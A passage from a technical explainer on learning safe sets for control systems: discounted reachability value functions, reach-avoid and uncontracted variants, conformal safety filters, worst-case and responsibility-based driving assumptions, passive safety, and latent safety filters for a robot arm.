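Reinforcement learning avoids the grid by fitting a neural network to V at sampled states. For each recorded step, the algorithm takes the margin h at the old state and the network's estimate of V at the new state. It uses the equation for V to combine them into a target, and adjusts the network towards that target.

The undiscounted equation has many solutions. For example, if we replace every value above −5 in the correct V for the braking car with −5, the equation still holds in every state, but a parked car now counts as unable to avoid failure. A calculation that starts from V = h still reaches the correct solution, but a neural network starts from random values and could converge to a wrong one.

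In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues dealt with this by adding a discount factor γ:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min{ h(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

This equation has exactly one solution. Suppose two guesses at V differ by at most e in any state. Taking a minimum or a maximum can't enlarge the difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so after one update the guesses differ by at most γe. This makes the update a contraction, so repeating it from any starting guess converges to that solution.

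Adding a discount factor γ slightly changes the problem being solved. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, the run ends now and the agent keeps its present safety margin, even if it was about to crash.

At (2, 3) with γ = 0.6, there is a 40% chance of stopping with a margin of 2, a 24% chance of stopping one step later with a margin of 0, and a 36% chance of reaching the crash, which scores −1. The average is +0.44.

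| Discount factor γ | V(0, 2) | V(2, 3) | Label for (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | −1 | −1 | doomed |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.61 | doomed |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.44 | safe |

The label is wrong for any γ below about 0.73. This kind of discounting can only make V too high, because it mixes in the present margin, which is never lower than the worst margin to come. Every mislabelled state is therefore one labelled safe when failure is already unavoidable.

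A γ of 0.6 is unusually low, but longer delays before failure cause the same error at much higher values. If a doomed system keeps a margin of 10 for 20 steps and then fails with a margin of −1, V has the right sign only when γ is above about 0.995. But a high γ makes learning slow. By the contraction argument, cutting the initial error by 99% takes up to 10 updates of every state at γ = 0.6, 44 at γ = 0.9 and 919 at γ = 0.995.

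With a discount, a state's label also depends on the size of h, not just its sign. Suppose the designer caps the margin at 0.5, so that h = min{d, 0.5}. The cap doesn't change the failure set or the sign of the undiscounted V. But at γ = 0.6, it changes the discounted value of (2, 3) from +0.44 to −0.16, which gives the state the right label. Large positive margins can make the discounted value positive even when failure is unavoidable, so a low cap on h is a simple precaution.

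### Reaching a goal without failing on the way

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to agents that have to reach a goal as well as avoid failure. Let ℓ(s) be zero or positive in the goal and negative outside it. With positive values meaning success, their equation is:

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(s), h(s) } + γ min{ h(s), max{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state) } }

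If the run ends early, the agent now gets credit only for what it has already achieved. Discounting therefore makes V too low, so the set of states labeled as successful is too small. Hsu and colleagues proved that this cautious estimate can be made as tight as the designer likes, and that Q-learning with this equation converges under conditions like those for ordinary Q-learning.

For the braking car, let the goal be a speed of 1 or less, so ℓ = 1 − v. The car can stop in time from any goal state with d at least 0. It can reach the goal in one step from (5, 2), where the discounted value is γ² + γ − 1. This is +0.71 at γ = 0.9 but −0.04 at γ = 0.6, so the method wrongly classifies a safe state as doomed at the lower discount factor. That error makes the car drive more slowly than it needs to, whereas the opposite error at (2, 3) leads to a crash. This approach requires the designer to specify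 a goal from which the car can stay safe.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted score that rewards the agent only when it first reaches a base set safely. For a fixed policy, this score is positive in exactly the same states as the undiscounted score. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers random environments and uses a value that is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal without failing.

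### Repairing the discount

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, moved the discount to a place where it can't change the sign. Adapted from reaching a target to avoiding failure, their update is:

V(s) = min{ h(s), γ max over actions of V(next state) }

Multiplying a number by γ moves it closer to zero but never changes its sign. At (2, 3) the value is −γ², which is −0.81 for γ = 0.9 and −0.36 for γ = 0.6. The update is still a contraction, so it has a single solution. The doomed states are exactly those with a negative value.

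The drawback is that the values become very small. For the braking car, every viable state now has a value of exactly 0, because the discount shrinks even a large margin to nothing over an unlimited time. A doomed state far from its crash has a value only slightly below 0, so a small error in the network can change the label. El-Hajj and colleagues' tests used a discount rate of 1 per second, which shrinks a failure ten seconds away to about 1/22,000 of its original size.

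Wang and Zhang therefore abandon margins and return to the backward passes, training one classifier per pass. A recorded step is a positive example if it involved no violation and ended in a state that the previous classifier accepted. The targets are always 0 or 1, so they don't fade as the horizon grows. The method needs only recorded data, not a model of the dynamics.

One paper compared its own method with two others on a car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and has to avoid a round obstacle. The second method used El-Hajj and colleagues' update and was given the car's dynamics. The third was FISOR, an earlier method that learns from recorded data with a discounted update. The test used 60,000 states, with correct labels computed on a grid. Overlap is the number of states labeled safe by both the method and the grid calculation, divided by the number labeled safe by at least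 one of them.

| Method | Overlap | Doomed states called safe | Safe states called doomed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| El-Hajj and colleagues | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

The method with the best overlap also made the dangerous mistake most often, while the one with the worst overlap didn't make it at all. For a safety application, the third column matters more than the second. The figures are averages over three training runs on a three-variable problem, so the small difference between the first two methods may not carry over to other systems.

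FISOR's caution is surprising because Fisac and colleagues' style of discounting makes V too high. Wang and Zhang attribute the caution to a threshold that doesn't match the true boundary. Learning from fixed data may also contribute, since a method can't count a safe action in a state's favor if the data hardly contain that action.

Their own method has the same limitation. They proved that it identifies viable states where the recorded behaviour took safe actions often enough, provided that outcomes aren't random and the classifier's error stays below a known bound in every relevant state. The method misses a viable state if the only way to avoid failure from there is an emergency manoeuvre that nobody recorded.

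In 17 simulated robot and driving tasks, Wang and Zhang used the classifiers to approve or reject the actions of a separately trained policy. Violations averaged 3% to 4% of the permitted limit of 10 units per run, the lowest of the seven methods they compared. This is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 units per run, while the stated objective was zero.

### Removing the discount

Lee and colleagues get a contraction with no discount at all. Their method, Contract2Reach, cuts the time horizon into slices and works backwards from the last one, where V = h. Within each slice, V depends partly on the next slice, which the algorithm has already solved, and partly on neighbouring states in the same slice:

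V(x, t) = min{ h(x), (1 − β) V(x, t + Δt) + β max over u of V(x + f(x, u)Δs, t) }

Here Δt is the time between slices, Δs is the length of a short step along the motion, and β = Δt/(Δt + Δs). Because β is below 1, the update is a contraction. As Δt and Δs shrink to zero, the solution converges to the true, undiscounted V. A state labelled safe is guaranteed to be safe only until the fixed horizon T.

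They compared it with DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation directly, and with a later version that also learns from simulated runs. The main safety measure was the false-safe rate. Of the states a network labelled safe, this is the share from which its own controller failed in simulation.

| System | Contract2Reach | DeepReach with simulated runs | Original DeepReach |
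|---|---|---|---|
| Drone moving vertically | 0.06% | 1.41% | 81.38% |
| Drone with 13 state variables | 0.24% | 0.14% | 3.71% |
| Artificial system with 40 state variables | 3.04% | 0.25% | 6.60% |

A network can approximately satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be useless as a safety check. For example, on the simplest system, the original DeepReach labelled nearly every state safe.

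The later DeepReach often got the boundary between safe and unsafe states badly wrong in the 40-variable test, although it appeared to win clearly. Lee and colleagues took 100 flat slices through the state space and compared each predicted boundary with the correct one. The later DeepReach produced the wrong number of boundary curves in 72% of the slices, against 27% for Contract2Reach, and produced no boundary at all in 9%. The false-safe rate hardly reflects these errors because it is measured on a million states chosen uniformly at random, very few of which lie near a boundary. A controller optimized for performance may spend much of its time near a boundary.

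Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, kept a discounted formulation but changed the network's training targets. Each target uses the worst margin over a run of random length, rather than a single step, and only sometimes includes the network's own estimate at the end of the run. On simulated and real humanoid robots that had to keep their balance and avoid collisions, this method located the boundary of the safe set more accurately than one-step updates did.

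### Combining safety with the task

A safety value on its own doesn't get the agent to do anything useful. Rao and colleagues put both objectives into a single update. The agent collects reward as usual, but the safety value of its current policy puts a ceiling on the total:

Q = (1 − γ) min{r, h} + γ min{ r + expected value of the next state, safety value }

A low safety value overrides a large expected reward when the agent chooses an action. Q and the safety value depend on each other, because the policy comes from Q and the safety value comes from the policy. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value on a faster schedule than Q. They prove that the process converges when there are finitely many states and actions. They also report near-zero violations at test time on simulated control tasks when using neural networks.

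Two details limit the guarantee. The safety value uses Fisac and colleagues' discount, so its safe set is exact only as γ approaches 1. Also, because the ceiling compares metres of clearance with points of reward, the designer has to rescale h to match the size of the task's returns. Rescaling doesn't change which states are failures, but it affects when safety takes priority over the task.

### Measuring how far to trust a learned V

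Another approach is to accept the network's errors and measure their size. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to set a margin for its next prediction.

The test was a simulated highway with ten state variables. A car has to overtake a slower vehicle without leaving the road or hitting an oncoming one. A simple controller drives straight ahead and ignores other vehicles. A learned safe policy takes over whenever the value function predicts that the simple controller's next state would be unsafe.

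The first stage sets the threshold for taking over:

1. Sample 10,000 states from recorded runs.
2. From each one, simulate the learned safe policy and compute the safety score it actually achieves.
3. Record how far the network overestimated that score, counting underestimates as zero.
4. Find the error that 94% of the samples stay within, and call it q.
5. During driving, hand over to the safe policy whenever the predicted value minus q is zero or less.

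For five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, q ranged from 0.87 to 2.37. The team also combined the five into an ensemble that uses the safe policy of whichever network is most confident. The team then ran 50 driving trials with each set-up.

| Controller | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 46% |
| Five single networks | 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6% |
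| Ensemble, choosing a network again at every step | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping one network until the danger has passed | 6% |

All the filters helped, but with 50 trials, the difference between crash rates of 2%, 4% and 6% is only one or two crashes, so the ranking of the better filters means little. The ensemble did well even though it included the network with the 22% crash rate, which is useful because a designer can't always tell in advance which network is the bad one.

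That network also had the largest q, and so the largest safety margin, which made it hand over to its safe policy earliest. Tabbara and colleagues think it did so badly because the larger margin made the car less safe. Early handovers put the safe policy in situations far from danger, which it had rarely seen in training, and there it behaved unpredictably.

The 94% is weaker than it looks. It applies to one state at a time, while a trial lasts up to 200 steps. It assumes that the states the car reaches while driving resemble those in the calibration data, and Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that changing the threshold changes which ones it reaches. The simulated score in step 2 also uses the discounted equation. With γ = 0.6, a perfect simulation of the braking car from (2, 3) would return +0.44 even though the car is doomed, so calibration would show no error in a network that predicts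 +0.44. The ensemble leaves the simple controller in charge if any one of the five networks predicts safety. If each is too optimistic 6% of the time, at least one could be too optimistic up to 30% of the time.

The second stage avoids these problems by testing the finished controller. It runs complete trials from random starting states and records whether each one enters the failure set, without using a discount or a value function. From the ensemble's 2 failures in 50 trials, one could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 12% of runs fail. This bound holds no matter how bad the networks are, but only for that controller and that distribution of starting states.

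### What still holds when V is a neural network

Most of the proofs above concern exact updates in every state. El-Hajj and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their method converges once a network replaces the exact function. Each training round applies the update and then fits a network to the result, and the fitting can enlarge differences that the update has just shrunk. Their results on two small systems closely matched the reference solutions, but this is evidence only about those systems. Li and colleagues likewise state that the learned version of their method doesn't guarantee safety by itself.

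Lee and colleagues quote a standard bound, for contractions with factor β, on how much approximation errors can harm the policy. If each fit is off by at most δ in any state, and each choice of action loses at most ε, the resulting policy's value is eventually within (ε + 2βδ)/(1 − β)² of the best possible. With ε = 0, the bound is 4δ for β = 0.5, 180δ for β = 0.9 and 19,800δ for β = 0.99. It is of little practical use for a large network, because δ is the worst error over all states and cannot be determined from a finite sample.

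Hsu and colleagues respond by treating the network as an "untrusted oracle". The network proposes an action, and a separate supervisor uses a model of the system to check the proposal before the robot acts. The guarantee of zero violations therefore depends on the supervisor and its model rather than on the network.

A safety guarantee can also be proved for the finished network without knowing how it learned. The proof uses the set of states where the network's value is zero or more. If none of these states is a failure and each has at least one action that leads to another state in the set, a controller that picks those actions can stay in the set forever, even if the network's values are far from the true V. The set of states with d at least 0 and v at most 1 meets both conditions. The set from the discounted values at γ = 0.6 does not, because it contains (2, 3), and even the best action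 from there leads to (0, 2), where the value is −0.6.

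## Setting failure conditions when other things move and change

In the braking problem, the wall never moves, the brakes always work equally well, and the controller always knows where the wall is. Real surroundings break all three assumptions. A designer can then compute the viable states without error and still be wrong about which ones are safe, for several reasons:

- Obstacles move. A state that was safe a second ago may be a failure now, even if the agent has done nothing.
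- Other people react to the agent. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, pointed out that a simulator can predict one driving policy's crash rate accurately and still be wrong about the next policy, which may do something odd that confuses human drivers.
- Friction and load change how far a car travels after it starts to brake.
- Sensors can't see a child behind a parked car.

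Adding variables to the state helps with some of this, but nobody can measure what a pedestrian will do next. The designer has to make an assumption about it, and that assumption can matter more than anything about the agent.

### How much room a car needs

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 5 m/s² stops in 4 seconds and 40 metres. If the controller takes half a second to react, the car covers another 10 m and the whole stop takes 4.5 seconds. Any further room it needs depends on what is in front of it.

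| In front of the car | Assumption | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | The car brakes at once | 40 m |
| Wall | The car reacts after 0.5 s | 50 m |
| Pedestrian | Walks towards the car at 1.5 m/s until it stops | 56.75 m |
| Oncoming car at 20 m/s | Reacts and brakes exactly as the first car does | 100 m |
| Oncoming car at 20 m/s | Keeps its speed until the first car has stopped | 140 m |
| Oncoming car at 20 m/s | Never brakes | No gap is enough |

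In 4.5 seconds the pedestrian walks 6.75 m and the oncoming car travels 90 m. The first car has the same speed, brakes and reaction time in every row after the first, but the answer ranges from 50 m to no answer. The 140 m in the fifth row only ensures that the first car has stopped by the time the other one arrives. If the other driver still doesn't brake, the cars collide at 20 m/s.

The distances also depend on the road surface. On a level road, tyres can't slow a car by more than roughly the friction coefficient times 9.8 m/s², so braking at 5 m/s² needs a coefficient of about 0.5. On a slippery road with a coefficient of 0.3, the 50 m in the second row becomes 78 m and the 140 m in the fifth becomes 224 m.

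### A worst-case opponent

The most cautious choice is to treat everything outside the agent's control as an opponent that wants it to fail. The value function for avoiding failure then needs a second optimisation:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state) }

A disturbance is anything the agent doesn't choose that affects the next state, such as a gust of wind, a patch of ice or a pedestrian's next step. The order of "max" and "min" determines who moves first. Here the opponent, which chooses the disturbance, moves after seeing the agent's action, so the agent can't rely on surprise, but the agent sees the result before it has to act again. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026), a dissertation on robots among moving obstacles, uses the continuous-time version of this game, in which the opponent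 can respond to the robot's actions so far but not to its future ones.

Suppose the wall in the braking problem is now an obstacle that can move one cell towards the car at each step. If failure still means d below 0, every state is irrecoverable, because the car has no reverse gear and the obstacle can hit it even when it is parked.

The usual objection to worst-case assumptions is that they leave the agent no safe action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy highway. No action can ensure that none of the other cars will hit it, and a rule against ever being in that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

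One response is to limit how the opponent can move. In one of Derajić's models, a pedestrian can walk at up to 1.2 m/s and turn by up to 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) per second. Within those limits, the pedestrian may do whatever is worst for the robot. Tighter limits give a larger safe set, but real pedestrians will exceed them more often. Derajić suggests choosing the limits from recorded walking speeds and turning rates, so that they cover most of what people do.

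An agent in this game also does not have to act as if the worst were already happening. A planner that commits to a whole path in advance must avoid every place the obstacle could reach, but an agent that can respond only needs a safe response to exist, which a non-negative V establishes. Derajić's safety filter therefore checks each command against the pedestrian's estimated current motion rather than the worst possible motion. V already accounts for the worst motion, since it is lower in places where a sudden turn would be dangerous.

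Neither reply works for the parked car in the braking problem. There, the designer has to restrict the opponent to reasonable behavior or change what counts as a failure.

### Everything that traffic may lawfully do

For each future moment, set-based prediction computes every position another road user could occupy while obeying a list of rules. These positions form the failure set for that moment. An action passes the check if the car's own possible positions never overlap with the failure set for the same moment.

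Suppose an oncoming car is travelling at 20 m/s and can speed up or slow down by 5 m/s². Four seconds later it could be anywhere from 40 to 120 m further along. If the speed limit is 20 m/s and the driver obeys it, the range shrinks to between 40 and 80 m. If the driver also stays on the correct side of the road, the car never enters our lane, so the failure set no longer includes it. The last three rows of the table then no longer apply.

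Krasowski used set-based prediction to check the lane changes of a learned highway driver. This guarantees that there will be no collision unless someone else breaks one of the listed rules, and it doesn't require estimating how likely each manoeuvre is. But people do break traffic rules, and the guarantee doesn't cover what happens when they do.

The list of rules can also be too short. Krasowski's intersection check was too cautious because it ignored right of way, so its predicted sets included drivers who would have yielded. Adding right of way would shrink those sets, but the car would then rely on every other driver to give way.

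### Responsibility and foreseeable behaviour

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, based their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), on the legal duty of care that human drivers have. This duty requires reasonable caution, but not planning for everything that could conceivably happen. RSS turns one interpretation of the duty into formulas.

When one car follows another, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

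vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the most the rear car might accelerate before it reacts, b is the braking it can be sure of, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

A situation becomes dangerous when the distance falls below this value. The rear car may then use its reaction time, after which it must brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. The proof that it never hits the car in front is by induction. Two cars can't collide without first getting too close, and when they first get too close, the formula guarantees enough room for the required braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for motion along the lane with a machine-checked proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems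 that combine control decisions with continuous motion.

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the rear car takes half a second to react and does not accelerate in that time, and b is 5 m/s². The required gap is then 10 m if B is 5 m/s², 25 m if B is 8 m/s², and 50 m if B is unlimited, since the front car could then stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject an unlimited B because traffic could not flow normally, and they argue that regulators should set the values.

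For two cars heading towards each other, RSS assumes that both will brake. With the same numbers, this gives the 100 m in the table. If the oncoming driver doesn't brake, RSS holds that driver responsible for the crash. The other car must still try to get out of the way if it can do so without causing another accident, but RSS doesn't guarantee that this will work.

So RSS replaces "no collision" with "no collision for which this car is responsible". In one of its examples, a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits the pedestrian but is not responsible. A designer who began with a list of harms would have put that collision in the failure set. RSS leaves it out, so a proof that the car complies with RSS does not rule it out.

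The case for accepting this is that it produces a car that can actually drive, under rules that courts and regulators can inspect. But across a large fleet, even a reasonable assumption can fail too often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that society will expect no more than one death per billion hours of driving. An assumption that most people would call reasonable could still kill someone once in a hundred million hours, which is ten times that rate.

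IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets a minimum list of assumptions that developers need to consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a set of scenarios. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) introduces the problem by asking whether a human driver would plan for a pedestrian beside the road to jump sideways into traffic at any moment. Guidance from IEEE (2024) covers how to find values for the assumptions, update them as a situation unfolds, and validate them. IEEE also states that complying with this guidance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

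### At rest when the collision comes

Roboticists have another way to assume worst-case behavior from others without counting every state as a failure. It is called passive safety, and it requires only that the agent be at rest if a collision happens. The other party may do anything within its physical limits, including walking or driving straight into the agent.

In the braking problem, the failure condition becomes "d is below 0 while v is above 0". Against an obstacle that can advance one cell per step, the car can now avoid failure from many states. It needs one more free cell for each braking step in which it is still moving.

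| Speed | Free cells needed, fixed wall | Free cells needed, advancing obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |

The states (1, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 3) also become irrecoverable. All the others that were viable in front of the wall stay viable. The new condition also means that after the obstacle has run into the stationary car, the car has to stay where it is, because moving while d is below 0 would be a failure.

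For the full-sized car, passive safety requires the 140 m in the fifth row of the table. This distance depends on the oncoming driver's speed but not on their cooperation. A stricter version, called passive friendly safety, also leaves the other party enough room to stop. If the oncoming driver starts to react only when the first car has come to rest, this adds 50 m, for a total of 190 m.

Passive safety suits a slow delivery robot better than a car on a motorway, where being stationary is dangerous. It also assumes that the agent can stop, which an aeroplane can't do. Nor could one of Derajić's simulated ground robots, which had a minimum speed of 0.25 m/s.

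### Failure sets that change with time

If the designer can predict how the surroundings will move, the signed function can depend on time as well as on the state:

V(s, t) = min{ h(s, t), max over actions of V(next state, t + 1) }

When other things move, a state's label can change even if the state itself doesn't. State (2, 3) is irrecoverable in front of a wall but harmless behind a bus that is pulling away at three cells per step. If nothing in the surroundings changes, V usually settles as the horizon grows, and the designer can compute it once. With moving obstacles, V may never settle, and each new prediction requires a new calculation. This takes seconds to minutes even for a robot with only a few state variables, but a moving robot has only a fraction of a second.

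In one method, Derajić computed V offline for 40,000 artificial scenes with up to four moving obstacles, which took about 20 hours on two graphics processors, and then trained a network on the results for another 15 hours. While the robot drives, the network receives two predicted maps of the distance to the nearest obstacle and produces a safe set for that moment in about 2 milliseconds. A planner then requires the last state of each planned path to lie inside that set.

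The network learns how much to subtract from h to get V, and this amount is never negative. V is never larger than h, so this constraint doesn't rule out the correct V. It also ensures that no error in the network can put the predicted obstacle inside the safe set. The network can still subtract too little and label an irrecoverable state as safe.

In the simulated test, a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s had to travel 15 m past six cylinders moving at 1 m/s. The robot could stop instantly, so it would have been safe among fixed obstacles anywhere it wasn't already touching one, but this wasn't true among cylinders moving twice as fast as it could. The figures are the share of 100 scenarios in which the robot reached the goal without a collision.

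| Planner | Looks 0.5 s ahead | Looks 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to predicted obstacles only | 33% | 74% |
| Learned safe set | 76% | 82% |

The learned set helped most when the planner couldn't look far ahead, because V accounts for what happens after the planned path ends. Even in the better case, nearly one run in five failed. Both planners assumed that each cylinder would keep its velocity, but the cylinders turned round at the edge of the test area. Derajić names this as a possible cause of the failures, though the experiment didn't test its effect separately. In trials with real pedestrians, the planner using the learned set succeeded in all ten runs and the distance-only planner in four.

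### One pedestrian at a time

Measuring positions relative to the robot can turn a moving failure set into a fixed one. A collision then means that the pedestrian is within a fixed distance of the robot, which was 0.8 m in Derajić's ground-robot tests. A second method therefore solves the game once, for one robot and one pedestrian, and reuses the solution for every pedestrian in view. The calculation took about 10 seconds and the training about five and a half minutes.

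To handle a crowd, the method takes a smoothed minimum of the separate values. The minimum correctly combines several signed functions h, but it isn't exact for V. Suppose the robot can avoid one pedestrian only by turning left and another only by turning right. Each value is positive, so their minimum is positive too, but the robot can't turn both ways and will hit one of them. Combining the harms first and then computing V would be exact, but it takes too much computation as the crowd grows.

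The robot finished about 95% of runs without a collision among 5 simulated pedestrians, 92% among 10 and 82% among 15, though the pedestrians made no effort to avoid it. The best of four other methods managed 64% with 15 pedestrians. Derajić gives three likely reasons for the remaining failures: several people together blocked every way out, some turned more sharply than the model allowed, and the robot detected others too late.

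### What the sensors can't see

Late detection is hard to fix in the policy, because a controller can't respond to something it doesn't know about. Derajić instead states a condition on the robot's sensors and speed. Anything still unseen must be far enough away that the robot can avoid it once it appears. For pedestrians who come into view at the edge of the sensor's range, this becomes:

detection range − (robot's top speed + pedestrian's top speed) × time between updates > collision distance + E

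Here E is the furthest that the region of unavoidable collisions extends beyond the collision distance. In the crowd test, the robot could detect pedestrians within 3.3 m and the collision distance was 0.8 m, so even with instant updates, E could be at most 2.5 m for the condition to hold. Derajić describes the region as extending "several meters" when a pedestrian walks straight at the robot at 1.2 m/s, so the test probably met the condition narrowly or not at all.

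Even this condition assumes that nothing blocks the view. Suppose a child might step out from behind a parked car 15 m ahead and then stand still. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², a car can stop in 15 m only if it is travelling at 10 m/s or less. The specification's writer has to decide whether the child counts as foreseeable, and that decision determines how fast the car may drive on every street with parked cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that assuming every hidden spot contains the fastest possible vehicle would make driving far too defensive.

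New information can also make a state suddenly unsafe. For example, when a pedestrian comes round a corner, a robot that was well inside the safe set computed from its last observation may be outside the set computed from the next one. The state must therefore stay inside each set while that set applies and also lie inside the new set when the switch happens. Derajić checks the condition at the switch separately.

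### When the road is slippery

A car's grip on the road is harder to observe than a pedestrian. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a car swerving around a stationary obstacle on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3. At 15 m/s, the car needs about 38 m to stop even with perfect braking, so steering may be the only way to avoid the obstacle. But steering too hard makes the car slide. The failure condition therefore covers both collision and sliding, with one function for the distance to the obstacle and another for the car's stability.

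The safe set was learned from more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional drivers. It shrank as speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, mostly because the region of unavoidable failure in front of the obstacle grew longer. The learned values were then used as a cost to train a steering policy in simulation. A second policy was trained with a cost that reflected only the present margin. Neither policy hit the obstacle in ten runs with different random seeds, but the policy trained on the safe set reached the target beyond the obstacle every time, while the other left the road or turned too far in three runs.

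In a single comparison at one speed, a real car on a test track reached a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s under a conventional planner.

Jiang and colleagues define their safe set by the worst-case game, with disturbances from the road and from errors in the vehicle model. However, they compute the training targets from the next state the car recorded, without searching for a worse one, so the learned set reflects the disturbances that occurred during those runs. Friction isn't one of the six state variables, so a car on an icy road would get the same label as a car with the same position and speed on a dry road, although only the car on the dry road might be able to avoid the obstacle. Jiang and colleagues leave varying friction and moving obstacles to future work.

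### When stopping is not safe

Many specifications treat a stationary vehicle as the safe fallback. SAE International's standard for driving automation uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Two incidents in San Francisco show that a specification has to define a safe state more fully than "stopped". The question of what counts as safe arises however a company builds its driving software.

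In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m while she was trapped underneath. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and explained that, after some collisions, the software could make a car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

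Pulling over was the most dangerous thing the car could do in this case, although it is normally the better choice because a car at the kerb is less likely to cause another crash than one in a traffic lane. A failure condition based on distance to visible obstacles would have missed the danger, because the sensors couldn't reliably locate the person under the car. The passive-safety condition from the braking problem covers this case, because under it any movement after a collision is a failure until someone has established that the way is clear.

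The opposite problem occurred in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across part of the city. Waymo driverless taxis stopped at intersections and held up traffic. According to Waymo, the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and the outage caused so many requests at once that replies were slow.

A car can wait at a dark traffic light for ten seconds without doing anything wrong, but waiting can cause harm depending on how long the car waits, where it waits and how many others are doing the same. A timer in the state can cover duration and location, like the countdown in the gearbox example: h = longest permitted wait − time spent stopped in an intersection. The number of cars waiting is not a property of any single car's state. Every car could pass its own check while the fleet blocks a route that an ambulance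 needs, so the operator needs a failure condition for the whole fleet, such as a limit on how many cars may wait for remote help in the same area.

The timer also conflicts with the lesson from the Cruise case. After a collision in an intersection, the timer would eventually require the car to move, while the passive-safety condition would require it to stay. Taking the minimum of the two functions would then make every available action a failure, so the designer must choose which condition takes priority. A reasonable rule is to suspend the timer after any contact until a person has checked around and under the car, even though the car will block the intersection in the meantime.

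## Learning failure conditions that cannot be written by hand

Every failure condition so far has been a formula over quantities that a system can measure, such as distance, engine speed or the time since the last gear change. Many harms have no such formula. A person can see that a robot has spilled a bag of sweets, torn the bag or frightened a bystander, but h(s) is hard to write for any of these. A spill depends on where each sweet lies inside a soft bag that the camera can't see into, and no sensor measures fear.

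When people cannot write a failure condition by hand, they can still recognise the failure in a picture, describe it in words or demonstrate how to avoid it. Each of these gives the agent less information than a formula would, so the designer has to make assumptions about the rest.

### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, taught a robot arm to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. Their method, the latent safety filter, works as follows:

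1. Record camera images and actions from the robot, including some failures.
2. Train a world model on the recordings. Its encoder compresses the images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state. Its transition model predicts the next z from the current z and an action.
3. Have a person label each recorded frame as a failure or not.
4. Train a classifier on z that gives negative scores to failure frames and positive scores to the rest. This classifier serves as h.
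5. Learn the safety value function V from sequences that the world model generates, using Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation. This step needs no more real failures.
6. While the robot works, predict the next z for each proposed action. If V is above a small threshold there, let the action through. Otherwise, use the action with the highest safety value.

The training in step 4 penalises safe frames that score below +δ and failure frames that score above −δ, where δ is a small positive number. The sign of the score therefore indicates whether a frame is safe or a failure, but its size isn't a distance, unlike d for the braking car. This matters because, with a discount, large positive scores can hide a coming failure.

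If the world model's predictions are random, the method also averages V over the possible next states. An action with a 90% chance of reaching a value of +1 and a 10% chance of reaching −1 scores +0.8 and passes, even though it makes failure unavoidable one time in ten. Nakamura and colleagues mention taking the worst of several samples instead.

They first tested the method on a problem with a known answer, a simulated car steering around a round obstacle. The filter received only small images and the car's heading. It wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A filter with access to the car's true position wrongly labelled 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. From 250 starting states where a collision was avoidable, the image-based filter avoided it in 240 and the position-based filter in 246, so working from images reduced performance only slightly here.

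### Blocks and sweets

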